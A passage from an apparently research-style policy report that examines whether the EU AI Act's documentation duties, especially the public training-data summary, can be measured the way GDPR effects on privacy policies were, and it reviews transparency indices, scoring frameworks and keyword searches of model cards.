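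The wording of the policies also suggests that the GDPR caused some of the change. Hosseini and colleagues compared how often phrases occurred before and after the deadline. In English policies, "data portability", the right to take one's data to another service, became about 12 times as frequent, and references to restricting the processing of data about 11 times. The GDPR grants both rights. When they repeated the test on Wagner's collection, which has a different mix of websites, "data portability" became about eight times as frequent. A company that wanted to reassure its users after a scandal would have had little reason to write about data portability.

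The scandal could still have had an indirect effect. It may have convinced some managers that regulators would take the new law seriously, leading them to order a full rewrite instead of just adding a paragraph. In that case the GDPR and the scandal jointly caused the extra text, and no study of dates can separate their effects. The comparison with the global set would help in principle. The scandal was news everywhere, and if it lengthened policies in both sets equally, subtracting one set's change from the other's would remove its effect.

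The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) can explain very little of what had changed in privacy policies by spring 2019. California passed the law on 28 June 2018, a month after the GDPR began to apply, and some of the "after" versions in the study by Linden and colleagues date from as late as May 2019, so it could have influenced them. But when Hosseini and colleagues checked the policies of about 2,500 popular websites in autumn 2019, fewer than 6% mentioned the CCPA.

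Together, the timing and the wording are strong evidence, even without a comparison group, that the GDPR caused most of the sudden change in late May. But they are much better for identifying the cause of a spike than for measuring slower changes, such as the text that companies added in the year before or after the deadline.

### When a deadline passed and the wording barely changed

The Californian law is also a useful test of whether policies always change when a privacy law takes effect. The CCPA took effect on 1 January 2020 and became enforceable on 1 July. It gave Californians the right to stop companies from selling their data and required those companies to put a link on their homepage with the exact words "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". Because the wording is fixed, researchers can detect compliance with a simple text search.

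Hosseini and colleagues ran that search on the most visited websites from December 2019. The share of homepages with the required wording rose from 0.6% to 4.1% by the end of July 2020 and was between 7% and 9% in early 2023. Companies used about 60 variants of the phrase. The low share doesn't prove that companies broke the law, because the CCPA binds only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of $25 million, and the researchers couldn't tell which sites met them.

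Changes within the policies are more revealing. In July 2020, phrases about the rights to opt out of sales and to know what a company has collected were only slightly more common than before enforcement, and by February 2021 that increase had disappeared. The clear change appears in early 2023, just after an amendment called the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA) took effect. By then, references to the right to correct one's data had more than tripled, and references to the right to limit the use of sensitive data were nearly five times as frequent. The CPRA introduced both rights. Phrases about the older rights had also become more common.

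Companies did write a good deal about the CCPA in 2020, even though the language of its specific rights hadn't spread much. Wagner found that policies that came to mention the law grew by about 1,100 words between December 2019 and June 2020, while the others became slightly shorter. Hosseini and colleagues have no scans between February 2021 and January 2023, so they can't say exactly when the wording changed, and part of the increase may come from companies slowly catching up with the original law.

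Even with these doubts, the contrast with the GDPR is large and suggests that a binding date alone isn't enough to produce a sudden change. The start of enforcement doesn't explain the pattern either. The wording changed little when the CCPA became enforceable, but it had changed by early 2023, before enforcement of the CPRA began.

Policies changed even more slowly in an older case. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, an agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. More than 15% of the policies in Wagner's collection still mentioned it in early 2016, and the share did not fall below 2% until 2018.

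The GDPR's duties and large fines began to apply on the same date. Under the AI Act, the duties for new general-purpose models and the enforcement of those duties start a year apart, so a study that copies the GDPR design and looks for a single spike might miss a gradual response.

### Language and spillover

The Californian case also shows a limit to spillover. In early 2023, Hosseini and colleagues found "Do Not Sell" links or statements from 153 companies based in 35 countries outside the United States, including 17 German companies. Yet no company in their sample with a German-language policy had such a link or statement on its homepage or in the policy. The sample has only a few dozen German-language sites, but the result fits the idea that spillover depends more on a document's audience than on where the company is based.

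The same may be true of the GDPR, and if so it affects the earlier estimate. Hosseini and colleagues applied their method both to the policies of sites popular in the EU and to Wagner's internationally popular sites, so their figures allow a second rough difference-in-differences, again our own calculation. Between April and June 2018, the average policy in Wagner's collection grew from 25 passages to 28. The average English policy in the EU collection went from 33 to 38, and the average German one from 22 to 42:

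- English: (38 − 33) − (28 − 25) = 2 passages
- German: (42 − 22) − (28 − 25) = 17 passages

The estimated effect is more than eight times as large for German policies. One likely reason is that many companies with English policies on the EU list serve customers worldwide, as do those in the comparison group, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes most of the law's effect. German policies have a more local audience. They also tend to cite the law article by article, which may have added text, and the German sample is small. But Linden and colleagues' figure of 254 words comes entirely from English policies, which is another reason to think it is too low.

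### German firms and their regulators

*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024), the strongest econometric study of the subject, does without a comparison group outside the law. It covers more than 585,000 privacy policies from over 75,000 German firms between 2014 and 2021, with one policy per firm per quarter where available. Software sorted the text into topics and identified paragraphs containing information that the GDPR requires. After the law took effect, the average policy covered about 50% more topics, and a word count weighted towards the required information rose by about 80%. Readability hardly changed, with one measure showing a slight improvement and the other a slight decline.

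Ganglmair and colleagues describe those results as before-and-after comparisons. To get closer to a causal estimate, they compared firms that the law affected to different degrees. Firms whose policies had fallen furthest short of the new requirements had the most to change, and they increased their disclosure more than the others. We would expect this pattern if the GDPR caused the change, but measurement error could also produce it to some extent. A firm that scored low in 2017 partly because the software misread its policy will tend to score higher the next time, even if the policy hasn't changed.

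The other comparison by Ganglmair and colleagues uses differences in regulators' budgets. Each of the sixteen German states has its own data protection authority, and some have much larger budgets per firm than others. The GDPR requires a privacy policy to contain specific items and to be easy to read. A regulator can check for the items fairly objectively, but readability is a matter of judgement and harder to enforce. In the paper's simple model of what a firm should do, a regulator that can afford only one kind of check looks for missing items. Firms expect this, so they supply the items and neglect readability. An unreadable policy is risky only if the regulator can afford both checks. The model therefore predicts that a bigger budget will improve readability but not disclosure.

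On one of the two readability measures, policies deteriorated less in German states with better-funded data protection authorities. The evidence on the other measure was weaker. Disclosure was no higher in those states, and if anything slightly lower. States didn't set these budgets at random, so something else could explain the difference in readability. For example, a rich state may have firms with better lawyers. But better lawyers would presumably have improved disclosure too, so they don't easily explain a difference that appears only in readability. The German results may not carry over to the rest of the EU. Ganglmair and colleagues cite survey evidence, from Johnson's review of the economics of the GDPR, that Germany and Sweden have the strictest regulators.

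No study has yet combined a long record from before 2018 with a comparison group that was clearly unaffected by the GDPR. The *Mannheim Privacy Policy Panel (MaPPP)*, by Ganglmair, Gambato and Krämer, contains about 1.8 million policies from more than 311,000 German firms. It begins in 2012, six years before the GDPR applied, but it includes no firms from outside Germany that could serve as a comparison group.

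Differences in regulators' budgets can't replace the missing comparison group, because they affect how strictly the GDPR is enforced, not whether it applies. The GDPR bound firms in every German state, and firms could supply the required items whatever their regulator's budget. A researcher who looked only at differences between states would have concluded that the GDPR had no effect on disclosure, even though German policies had come to cover 50% more topics.

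## What the AI Act makes developers publish, and when

The third premise is that compliance with the AI Act is visible in public documents. Researchers who studied the GDPR could take this for granted, because Articles 12 to 14 of that law require organisations to tell people how they use their data, whether they collected the data from those people or got them elsewhere. Websites do this in their privacy policies, so the policies are the natural thing to measure.

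The GDPR also requires organisations to keep internal records of how they process data and show them to the regulator on request. Most of the AI Act's documentation duties resemble these records more than they resemble privacy policies.

### Who receives each document

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose AI models four duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page has the official wording as of July 2026. Other articles cover high-risk systems and notices to users.

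| Duty | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a model, Article 53(1)(a) | The regulator, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| Information for firms that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Those firms | 2 August 2025 |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Nobody in particular | 2 August 2025 |
| Training-data summary, Article 53(1)(d) | The public | 2 August 2025 |
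| Technical files on high-risk systems, Article 11 | Authorities and certification bodies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Instructions for high-risk systems, Article 13 | Organisations that use the systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of high-risk systems, Articles 49 and 71 | The public, with exceptions | Probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Notices to users and marks on AI-generated content, Article 50 | People who use AI or see its output | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some marks |

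The technical documentation describes how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include the computing power used for training and the model's energy consumption. The provider must give the documentation on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, and officials must keep it confidential.

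Firms that build products on a model receive a separate set of information. The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the type and origin of its training data. Providers may protect their trade secrets and can share the rest privately with customers. A provider with thousands of customers may find it simpler to put some of this information on a public web page, but its absence from a provider's website is not evidence of a breach.

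EU law lets rights holders opt out of having their works mined for data, so a provider must have a copyright policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. Article 53 doesn't require the provider to publish the policy.

The high-risk rules mostly bind other companies, such as the makers of software that scores exams. These companies give technical files to national authorities and the bodies that certify products, and instructions to the organisations that use the software. The public part is a database where, under the European Commission's *Article 49*, providers must register systems for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists before putting them on the market. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the database is open to everyone, apart from entries in certain security-related areas. Providers register systems for policing, migration and border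 control in a closed section, and those for critical infrastructure in national registers.

Providers must also register a system if it falls into one of the listed areas but they have concluded that it isn't high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, also cut two items from these entries, including the provider's summary of its reasons for that conclusion. The public will therefore learn that a company considers its system exempt, but won't see its full reasoning.

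Article 50 requires disclosures that the public can see. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, among other things. The evidence of compliance is a label in a chat window or a mark in an image file, so a researcher measuring the change would need saved screens and outputs from before August 2026. An archive of company documents would be little help.

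### One public requirement out of 31

*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, measures this imbalance. It lists the 25 requirements the Act places specifically on general-purpose models and labels each as either a disclosure, meaning the provider must give someone information, or a substantive requirement, meaning the provider must do something else, such as protect the model against hackers. It also records whether each disclosure goes to a government body, a firm building on the model or the public. Most of the requirements are disclosures, but only one is a disclosure to the public.

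A later version of the analysis, *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, lists 31 requirements, of which 87%, or 27, are disclosures. Again, only one of these, the training-data summary, must be made public. The increase from 25 to 31 requirements suggests that the total depends on how finely one divides the legal text, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much. The number of public disclosures is more reliable because anyone can check it against Article 53.

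The count treats all requirements as equal, although a long summary of training data may be more useful to the public than several minor notifications. It also leaves out Article 50 and the high-risk database, which aren't specific to general-purpose models. Still, the imbalance is real. Bommasani and colleagues compared the final Act with the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 and found that the Parliament had put much more emphasis on public disclosure. The team had published a proposal with the same emphasis, so it wasn't neutral on the negotiations, but that doesn't affect the count.

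A developer can therefore comply with nearly all of these requirements without publishing anything new. Suppose a company had poor records in 2024 but by 2026 has a complete file for the AI Office, a detailed information pack for its customers and a working copyright policy. A study of public documents would find only one new form, the training-data summary. Researchers who used that form to measure the effect of the whole Act would badly underestimate what the law had changed inside the company. The third premise holds for the training-data summary, so a study that copies the GDPR design should limit its conclusions to that summary.

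### What the summary must contain

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the required form. The form covers every stage of training, from initial training on huge amounts of text to fine-tuning. It doesn't cover material that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it.

The opening section identifies the provider and the model, and gives the date the model went on the EU market. If the model is a modified version of another one, the provider must name the original. The provider then ticks one of three size bands for each type of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A developer could therefore go from training on 11 trillion tokens of text to 100 trillion without changing its answer. The provider must also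 describe the kinds of content and the languages, and give the date it last collected data.

The middle section lists the data sources. Providers must give more detail about some sources than others, partly because the European Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of large ones, with links where available | Names of smaller ones |
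| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and the type (text, images and so on) | Who licensed the data |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that aren't already public |
| Web pages it crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site and the top 10% of domains | Other domains and individual works |
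| Data from its users | Whether it used any, from which products, and the type | Amounts |
| AI-generated data | Names of the AI models that produced it, if on the market, and some information about others | Amounts |

OpenAI named Shutterstock in its voluntary description of GPT-4o, but the rule on licensed data allowed it to name no partner in the GPT-5.5 form. The template has only a yes-or-no question and boxes for the type of data, so a provider can fill it in correctly and disclose less about licensed data than it once did voluntarily. The European Commission reasoned that rights holders who have signed a licence already know about it. Shutterstock does, but a photographer who sells through an agency may not know which AI companies the agency has dealt with.

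A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for training. If a developer trained on public text datasets totalling 5 trillion tokens, it would have to name any dataset over 150 billion tokens. No developer has to name more than 33 datasets per type of data, because 34 datasets at more than 3% each would exceed 100%. A developer that used 50 datasets of equal size, each 2% of the total, could describe them all in general terms without naming any.

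For crawled pages, the provider ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that crawled 20 million domains would list 2 million of them, but a photographer's personal website would probably be too small to appear. The European Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

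The form's questions about user data overlap with the GDPR, which already requires a company that trains models on its customers' conversations to tell them so, usually in its privacy policy. The European Commission states that the summary doesn't replace this information. A researcher would need to check whether the privacy policy already contained these answers before crediting the AI Act with a new disclosure.

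The last section covers how the provider processed the data. The provider must describe what it did to respect copyright opt-outs, which makes part of its copyright policy public after all. It must also describe in general terms how it kept illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, out of the training data.

The template sets a minimum, and most sections have an optional box for further comments. This helps a causal study separate required disclosures from voluntary ones. An answer to a compulsory question is a plausible effect of the law, though the company might have published the same fact anyway. The legal duty alone can't explain why a developer discloses more than the form requires.

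### The Code of Practice and the open-source exemption

Until the EU has technical standards for these duties, providers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't rely on it must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. The code dates from July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

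The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) covers documentation meant mainly for the AI Office and for firms that build on a model, not for the public. The copyright chapter encourages but doesn't require signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Signatories commit to publishing shortened versions of their safety frameworks and of their risk reports on individual models, to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information.

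These safety documents could be a second public sign of the Act's effect, but they are harder to interpret than the summary. The commitment is conditional, and some developers were publishing safety documents before the Code existed, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. A developer that publishes a new safety report in 2026 could therefore be continuing an earlier practice.

The Code may also increase disclosure indirectly. Once a company has written a document for the AI Office, publishing part of it takes little extra work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how open they are, reports evidence that the Code affects the substance of what companies disclose. One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code, as the index acknowledges. Such publication would still be voluntary, so its absence wouldn't show that a company had ignored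 the Code.

Open-source models get a partial exemption. Their providers don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other firms, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Many companies release their models' parameters under more restrictive licences, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so a model that anyone can download isn't necessarily exempt.

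The exemption gives developers a reason to publish more, because those that publish the parameters and architecture avoid two other duties. Any resulting disclosure would be an effect of the Act, although no article requires it.

Open-source developers also provide an early test of whether a simple keyword search can detect the Act's influence. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets. Their search covered all public projects created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. Of about 4.2 million descriptive pages, only 2,000, or less than 0.05%, matched the Act's name, its number or the abbreviation "AIA". Many were false matches, partly because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

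The pages that did mention the Act mainly asserted that a project complied or that users were responsible for complying, and some stated that the Act didn't apply because the model wasn't general-purpose. Most projects on the site are probably outside Article 53, and nobody has to name the Act to comply with it, so the low number isn't evidence that developers are breaking the law. Searching for legal phrases worked for privacy policies, where the share that mentioned "legitimate interest" more than doubled in five months, but a similar search of AI documentation would find very little even if developers had changed what they disclose.

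### When each duty applies

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, which covers fines for providers of these models, did not start to apply on that date, according to the amended *Article 113* as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The Commission issued the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before providers had to use it. The AI Office had consulted on its contents in the summer of 2024 and later circulated a preliminary version. Developers could therefore prepare the underlying information, but they had little time to fill in the final form early. By contrast, companies had the GDPR's final text for two years before it applied.

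The summary is due by the time a model goes on the EU market, and the provider must publish it on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. Each new model therefore has its own deadline, unlike websites under the GDPR, which all had the same one. The summary for GPT-5.2 was due in December 2025, seven months before the date on OpenAI's form. If providers fill in the template's field for links to earlier versions, researchers should be able to tell a late summary from a revised one. A provider that trains a model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

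Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries, so a missing summary for a model from 2024 is not yet a sign of non-compliance. These providers may leave gaps if they can't recover the information or if finding it would be disproportionately difficult, but they must identify and explain the gaps.

Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and corrections, and fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the European Commission's *The Commission's enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls talks with companies its "first tool of choice" for the most advanced models and says it will use its new powers if talks are not enough.

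The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check work by work whether particular content was used to train a model. The office can easily spot an empty field but will find it much harder to challenge a vague or inaccurate answer. Ganglmair and colleagues found that German firms in a similar situation under the GDPR supplied the required items without making their privacy policies much easier to read. If AI developers respond the same way, they will complete the template but give answers that tell readers little.

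Most of Article 50 also began to apply on 2 August 2026, the day enforcement started for general-purpose models. Providers whose generative AI systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

The European Union postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and exam scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, so some companies may have already written documents to meet that deadline.

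The postponement doesn't mention the article on registration. Read literally, the law has required companies to register high-risk systems since August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The registration database is therefore unlikely to fill up before then. It may also fill slowly afterwards, because systems already on the market generally have to comply only once their makers significantly change the design, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Researchers who want to study high-risk systems still have about a year to collect the "before" documents, but they will have to ask companies for most of them.

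## What counts as a change in disclosure

The GDPR studies compared old and new versions of the same privacy policy. The fourth premise is that researchers can compare the documents AI developers publish in the same way. They first have to decide what to count, because "more disclosure" can mean at least six different things.

| What may change | The question to ask |
|---|---|
| Existence | Has the developer published the document at all? |
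| Length | How much text is there? |
| Coverage | Which of the required topics appear in it? |
| Specificity | How precise is the information on each topic? |
| Accuracy | Is the information true and complete? |
| Practice | Has the developer changed how it collects or uses data? |

### More of one and none of another

More documents don't necessarily mean more disclosure, because a document can be almost empty. In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that 66% of the models on Hugging Face had a card, the page that describes a model to potential users. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues had put the share at 44%. Mojica-Hanke's team checked only that the file existed, not that it had any meaningful content. Among the site's demo apps, 99.5% had a card, because an app needs one with some settings to run.

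A longer disclosure doesn't necessarily cover more either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes Google's answer to a question about the computing power it used for training. The answer is almost 100 words long and gives only reasons for withholding the figure. Google acknowledged that it had not made the information public for 30 of the Index's 100 questions, and Amazon acknowledged the same for 33. Companies used to leave such answers blank, so a word count would record these replies as an increase in disclosure.

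A developer can cover a topic without being specific about it. For example, it could describe the languages, countries and types of website its crawler visited without naming any domains. A newspaper publisher would learn that the developer had crawled news sites, but not whether its own was among them. A disclosure can also become less specific while covering the same topics. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported using 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips to train a model. For a newer model in 2025, it reported about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia, and its score did not change.

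A precise statement can also be false. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules on AI training data with American food labels, which give the amounts of some nutrients to the milligram. In 1994, the US food regulator tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated how much vitamin A and C they contained.

A developer can disclose a practice accurately without changing it, for example by reporting that it trains on its users' conversations and continuing to do so. Practice can also change without any new document. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a post announcing the retirement of two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements. A study of new documents would miss that response. If retired models tend to be poorly documented, removing them would also raise the average quality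 of documentation by changing which models are counted.

A developer's disclosure can get shorter when its practices improve. The image-model company Bria reports that it trained its model only on licensed data, and the Commission's template requires very little information about such data. If another developer stopped crawling the web and bought licences instead, its summary would probably shrink. Many photographers would welcome that change, but it would count as a loss of transparency in a study that measured document length.

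### A new model gets a new document

Linden and colleagues could compare two versions of one privacy policy and attribute any difference to the website's own edits. An AI developer's document usually describes one model. When the developer releases another model, it writes another document and may leave the old one online unchanged. A before-and-after study would then naturally compare documents about two different products.

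A developer can lose points in the Index because the Index assessed a different model, as in one of its own examples of declining openness. In 2024 it assessed the French developer Mistral on Mistral 7B, a model anyone could download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, whose parameters Mistral has not released. Mistral therefore lost the point given for releasing parameters. The two products do differ in openness, but the lost point doesn't mean that Mistral withdrew anything it had already released.

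Similarly, OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it enforces its rules on acceptable use, but wrote much less about this in the card for its later model o3. OpenAI appears less open if a researcher counts only the newest document, but not necessarily if they count everything readers can still find. Studies of privacy policies rarely face this choice, because a new policy replaces the old one.

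Researchers also have to choose between counting models, families of models and providers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers against 21 documentation criteria based on the AI Act, with a maximum score of 42. Three of Google's Gemma models each scored 31, as did two models from OpenAI and two from Meta. Models from the same provider often share documents and the people who write them, so 39 models provide less evidence than 39 independent cases would. If each provider has m models, a standard approximation is:

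effective number of cases = number of models ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the scores of a provider's models are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than the scores of any two models, and 1 when they are identical. With an average of three models per provider, the sample is equivalent to 13 independent cases if ρ is 1 and about 20 if ρ is 0.5.

Averaging scores across models can also produce a false trend. Suppose one provider scores 60 for disclosure on every model it releases, and another scores 20. In 2024 each releases one model, so the average is 40. In 2026 the first again releases one, but the second releases four. The average per model falls to 28, although neither provider's scores have changed. The average per provider stays at 40.

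Counting providers avoids this error but hides differences between a company's models. In *MÖVE*, the larger model in the Swiss Apertus family scored 38 and the smaller one 32. A single training-data summary covers both, so the gap must come from their other documentation or from the scoring. For the training-data summary, the provider is usually the better unit to count, because it decides what to publish and the law holds it responsible.

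"Before" is harder to define for AI models, too. For a privacy policy, it means the same page a few months earlier, but for a new AI model it can mean the document for the previous model, which may have been smaller or trained on different types of data. A developer that trains a model on video for the first time has more to describe than it did for its previous model, with or without a law.

Like privacy policies, some AI documents change over time. Developers revise their safety frameworks, which set out how they manage serious risks, and *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to them. Researchers can also recover earlier versions of model cards on Hugging Face, which keeps a history of edits to each one. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish safety frameworks or model cards, whereas it does require them to publish a summary of their training data.

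The closest equivalent for the summaries will come from models that were on the market before August 2025, whose summaries are due by August 2027. Researchers will be able to compare what was public about each model before and after its summary is published, though these models will be older and some of the summaries may have gaps.

### Why a fall of 17 points is not a trend

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published since 2023 by a team led from Stanford, is the best-known attempt to track how open AI developers are over time. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company's flagship model. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. A company's score is the number of indicators on which it discloses enough.

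Two team members scored each answer independently in 2025 and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then sent each company its scores and let it respond. Companies clarified or added information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents this as a decline, though it mentions that the criteria had changed. The list of companies had changed as well. The Index scored 14 companies in 2024 and 13 in 2025, of which only nine were the same. Using the scores in the Index and on its official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), we can separate the two groups:

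| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies, 2024 | 58 |
| The nine scored in both years, 2024 | about 55 |
| The same nine, 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies, 2025 | 41 |

By this calculation, the same companies' scores fell by an average of five or six points. The other two-thirds of the drop came from changes in which companies were in the sample. The five companies that left had averaged about 63, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

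Even the smaller fall came from two companies, Mistral and Meta, which lost 37 and 29 points. OpenAI lost 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, gained 16. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost fewer than 10. On average, the seven companies other than Mistral and Meta gained about two points.

We can't attribute these same-company changes to the companies' behaviour alone, because only nine of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition are unchanged. Another 36 are adapted from the old list, and 55 are new. Some of the adapted indicators became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list those it trained the model to have. Others became easier to meet. For instance, companies now have to disclose only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.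 For the nine unchanged indicators, the Index describes individual gains and losses but gives no overall score.

How the team collected information also matters. In 2023 it searched for public information itself, and the average score was 37. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58 on the same indicators. Much of that rise came from companies publishing new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each, because the team had asked for it. The EU was completing the AI Act that spring, so a researcher who saw only the two averages could easily have mistaken the rise for an early effect of the law.

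In 2025, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. The team wrote the reports for the other companies it scored, and those companies scored about half as much on average as the ones that submitted their own. Mistral was one of the companies that didn't submit a report, so part of the fall in its score may reflect who wrote the report. This can't explain the whole difference between the two groups, because companies that submitted no report also did slightly worse on six indicators that anyone can check from public material.

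The Index is more useful as a baseline for the AI Act than as a record of a trend. It assessed the models that were companies' flagships in May 2025, before the duty to publish summaries began, and its team doubts that the EU's Code of Practice had affected how much companies disclosed. Companies that signed the Code already scored 11 points higher than those that didn't, so a later gap between them would not by itself be evidence that the Code worked.

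The team also expects the Act to raise scores in later editions. It aligned the new data indicators with the Commission's template, but the match isn't perfect. One indicator is whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data, which only IBM did, but a company can complete the template without naming any. The indicators that match a compulsory question would therefore be a better measure of the Act's effect than the total score out of 100.

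### Grading a training-data summary

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has a more detailed method designed for the template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into 242 questions, or metrics. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. Giving the date the model went on the EU market has a weight of 1, and naming the provider has a weight of 5. The four metrics on the list of crawled domains each have a weight of 25, the highest in the section on crawling.

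The metrics produce two scores. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether people can access it and understand it well enough to act on it. The final percentages count only questions that apply to the model, so a developer that used no AI-generated data isn't penalized for leaving the fields about such data blank.

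The difference between the scores is clearest when a summary describes crawling but has no proper list of domains. This seems to be the case for Bielik, a language model from the open collaboration SpeakLeash. Its section on crawled data scored 84% for transparency and 51% for usefulness. We worked back from the weights, and these scores fit a summary that failed all four metrics on the domain list and passed nearly everything else. The list accounts for 50 of the 370 points available for transparency, but 50 of the 103 for usefulness. A publisher looking for its own site in the summary would probably think the lower score fairer.

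The framework includes accuracy, which the other instruments largely leave out, but an outsider can't measure it well. One metric, for example, is whether the list of domains is accurate. An evaluator who has only public documents can notice a contradiction or an impossible date but can't compare the list with the training data, so a high mark for accuracy means only that the evaluator found no errors.

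Combined with the rule on questions that don't apply, this creates a loophole. Suppose a developer admits to crawling the web, provides no list of domains and scores 51% for usefulness on that section. The next year it reports that it did no crawling, so most of the questions no longer apply and the low score disappears. The developer may have stopped crawling, or it may have raised its overall score by concealing it, and a researcher can't tell which from the score alone.

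There is also less evidence that different people would give the same marks. For the first five assessments, one evaluator scored each document and a second verified the result, with no recorded disagreements. This tests agreement less well than the independent scoring in the Index, because the second evaluator had already seen the first one's marks.

The framework would measure the law's effect better with two adjustments. Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that go beyond the minimum. A researcher should score these fields separately, since the law doesn't require them. The researcher would also have to apply the questions to older documents, such as system cards and technical reports, because no developer could fill in the template before the Commission issued it.

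### Counting mentions of the Act

Searching for the law's name takes much less work. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million Hugging Face cards. Two people read the 2,000 that matched the search terms and found that 1,394, or 0.033% of all the cards, referred to the AI Act. Their labels agreed on 95% of the cards they read, so the count is fairly reliable, but it is a poor measure of how many developers obey the law.

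About four-fifths of the 1,394 cards name the Act in a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually only a sentence or a short paragraph long. Another 137 name it because it is part of their subject matter, for instance where a developer trained a model on the text of the law. One owner wrongly claimed that the Act itself exempts models trained with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations, a figure that comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A card can name the Act without containing any information about training data.

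A developer can also disclose what the Act requires without mentioning the Act. Microsoft published a file about its Phi-4 model whose structure resembles the Commission's template, but Blankvoort and colleagues found no indication that Microsoft meant it as the legally required summary. A keyword search could miss such a file. The file also shows that a published document can disclose little. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data to train the model by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

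Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also have only English-language text from a single point in time. Repeating the search would show whether developers mention the law more often, but a rise could come entirely from copied disclaimers.

### Which change to measure

The right outcome to measure depends on what the disclosure is for. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps between transparency rules and the protection they are meant to provide, and each affects how changes in disclosure should be measured.

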